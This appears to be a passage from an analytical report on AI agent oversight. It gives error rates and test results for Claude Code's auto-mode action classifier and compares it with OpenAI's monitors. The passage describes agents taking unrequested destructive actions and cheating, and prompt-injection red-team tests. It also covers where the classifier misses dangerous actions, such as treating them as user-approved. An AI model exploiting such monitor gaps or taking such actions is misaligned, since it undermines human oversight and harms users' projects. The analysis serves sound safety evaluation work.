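Anthropic has published error rates for a classifier that acts on every alert automatically. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. The classifier doesn't check edits within the user's project or actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. For all other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block. If the answer is yes, the same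 model considers the action again, reasoning before it answers.

Engineers set the classifier's operating point through the wording of its instructions, since it has no numerical threshold to adjust. The instructions tell the fast filter to err on the side of blocking and the second stage to reason carefully.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 staged data leaks |
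|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received and kept about 89% of the harmful ones in the real cases. The example service needed its second model to clear 99% of harmless sessions and keep 90% of harmful ones. The second stage came close on harmful cases, but clearing 95% of harmless sessions instead of 99% would give the service's staff about five times as many false alarms.

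The false-alarm rate is fairly precise for the traffic tested, since it is based on about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls. The calls came from Anthropic's own employees, so other users could have a different rate. The miss rate is much less certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases (17%), which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic also used those 52 cases to tune the fast filter, so its results may look better than they would on new cases. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so the miss rate excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

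In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Stricter instructions could block more of these actions but would also block actions that users had approved. Anthropic tried changing the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

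All of these rates are per action. If the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 50 harmless actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm when the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the chance could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20%. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, although some of those blocks were presumably correct.

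A false alarm usually does little harm because the agent receives the refusal and tries another way to do the task. Claude Code brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If errors were independent, the classifier would refuse all of three given harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. But an agent may retry an action in nearly the same form, and the classifier may repeat its mistake, so false escalations will be far more common.

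### What outsiders and paid testers found

Later tests covered a strengthened version of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen.

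On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that total includes the attacks Anthropic had used for the improvements, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the new version, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from blocking more actions.

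Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. If repeats of a scenario usually have the same outcome, the effective sample is nearer to 72, and the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate for each model is about 4% rather than 0.4%.

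The zero result also gives little evidence about the classifier. Without additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no otherwise successful attempts for auto mode to stop.

The same test gives an outside measurement of OpenAI's auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. The other 31% of otherwise successful attacks still succeeded, which is a reason for caution about the claim that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. However, the test used hidden instructions, which are different from agents that decide for themselves to cheat, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

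Anthropic also compared the classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, gave them coding work in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

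The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if dangerous commands were rare. The planted commands are therefore better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate. If reviewers at the example service were as inattentive as the testers, they would dismiss most of the harmful sessions that the monitor caught.

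Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a working company database. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

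### How the systems differ

| System | Alarm unit | What triggers an alert | Severity levels | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | A conversation | The monitor's severity rating | Include a moderate and a highest level | Safety and security staff review it |
| OpenAI's security tool, June and July | An event in the network or an account | Scanning or unusual account activity | None reported | On-call staff investigate and decide |
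| OpenAI's monitoring since the incident | Activity in a training or evaluation run | Signs of misaligned or dangerous behaviour | The most severe alerts page staff | Staff pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false |
| Claude Code's auto mode | An action | A yes from both stages | None when deciding | Software blocks the action, and a person takes over after repeated blocks |

The accounts described here give both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate only for auto mode. Outsiders have tested how well auto mode stops attacks, but its false-alarm rate comes only from Anthropic. OpenAI also produced its own figures on its coding-agent monitor and its own results from running its safeguards on records of the incident.

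The systems can tolerate different numbers of false alarms largely because they respond to alarms differently. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is 40 times the example service's α. At that rate, if each session on the example service contained a single action and staff had to review every block, they would get about 4,000 false alarms a day. Auto mode can run at that rate because after most false alarms the agent only has to try again. A monitor that pages engineers at night and stops a large evaluation needs a much lower false-alarm rate, or a quick check before it pages anyone.
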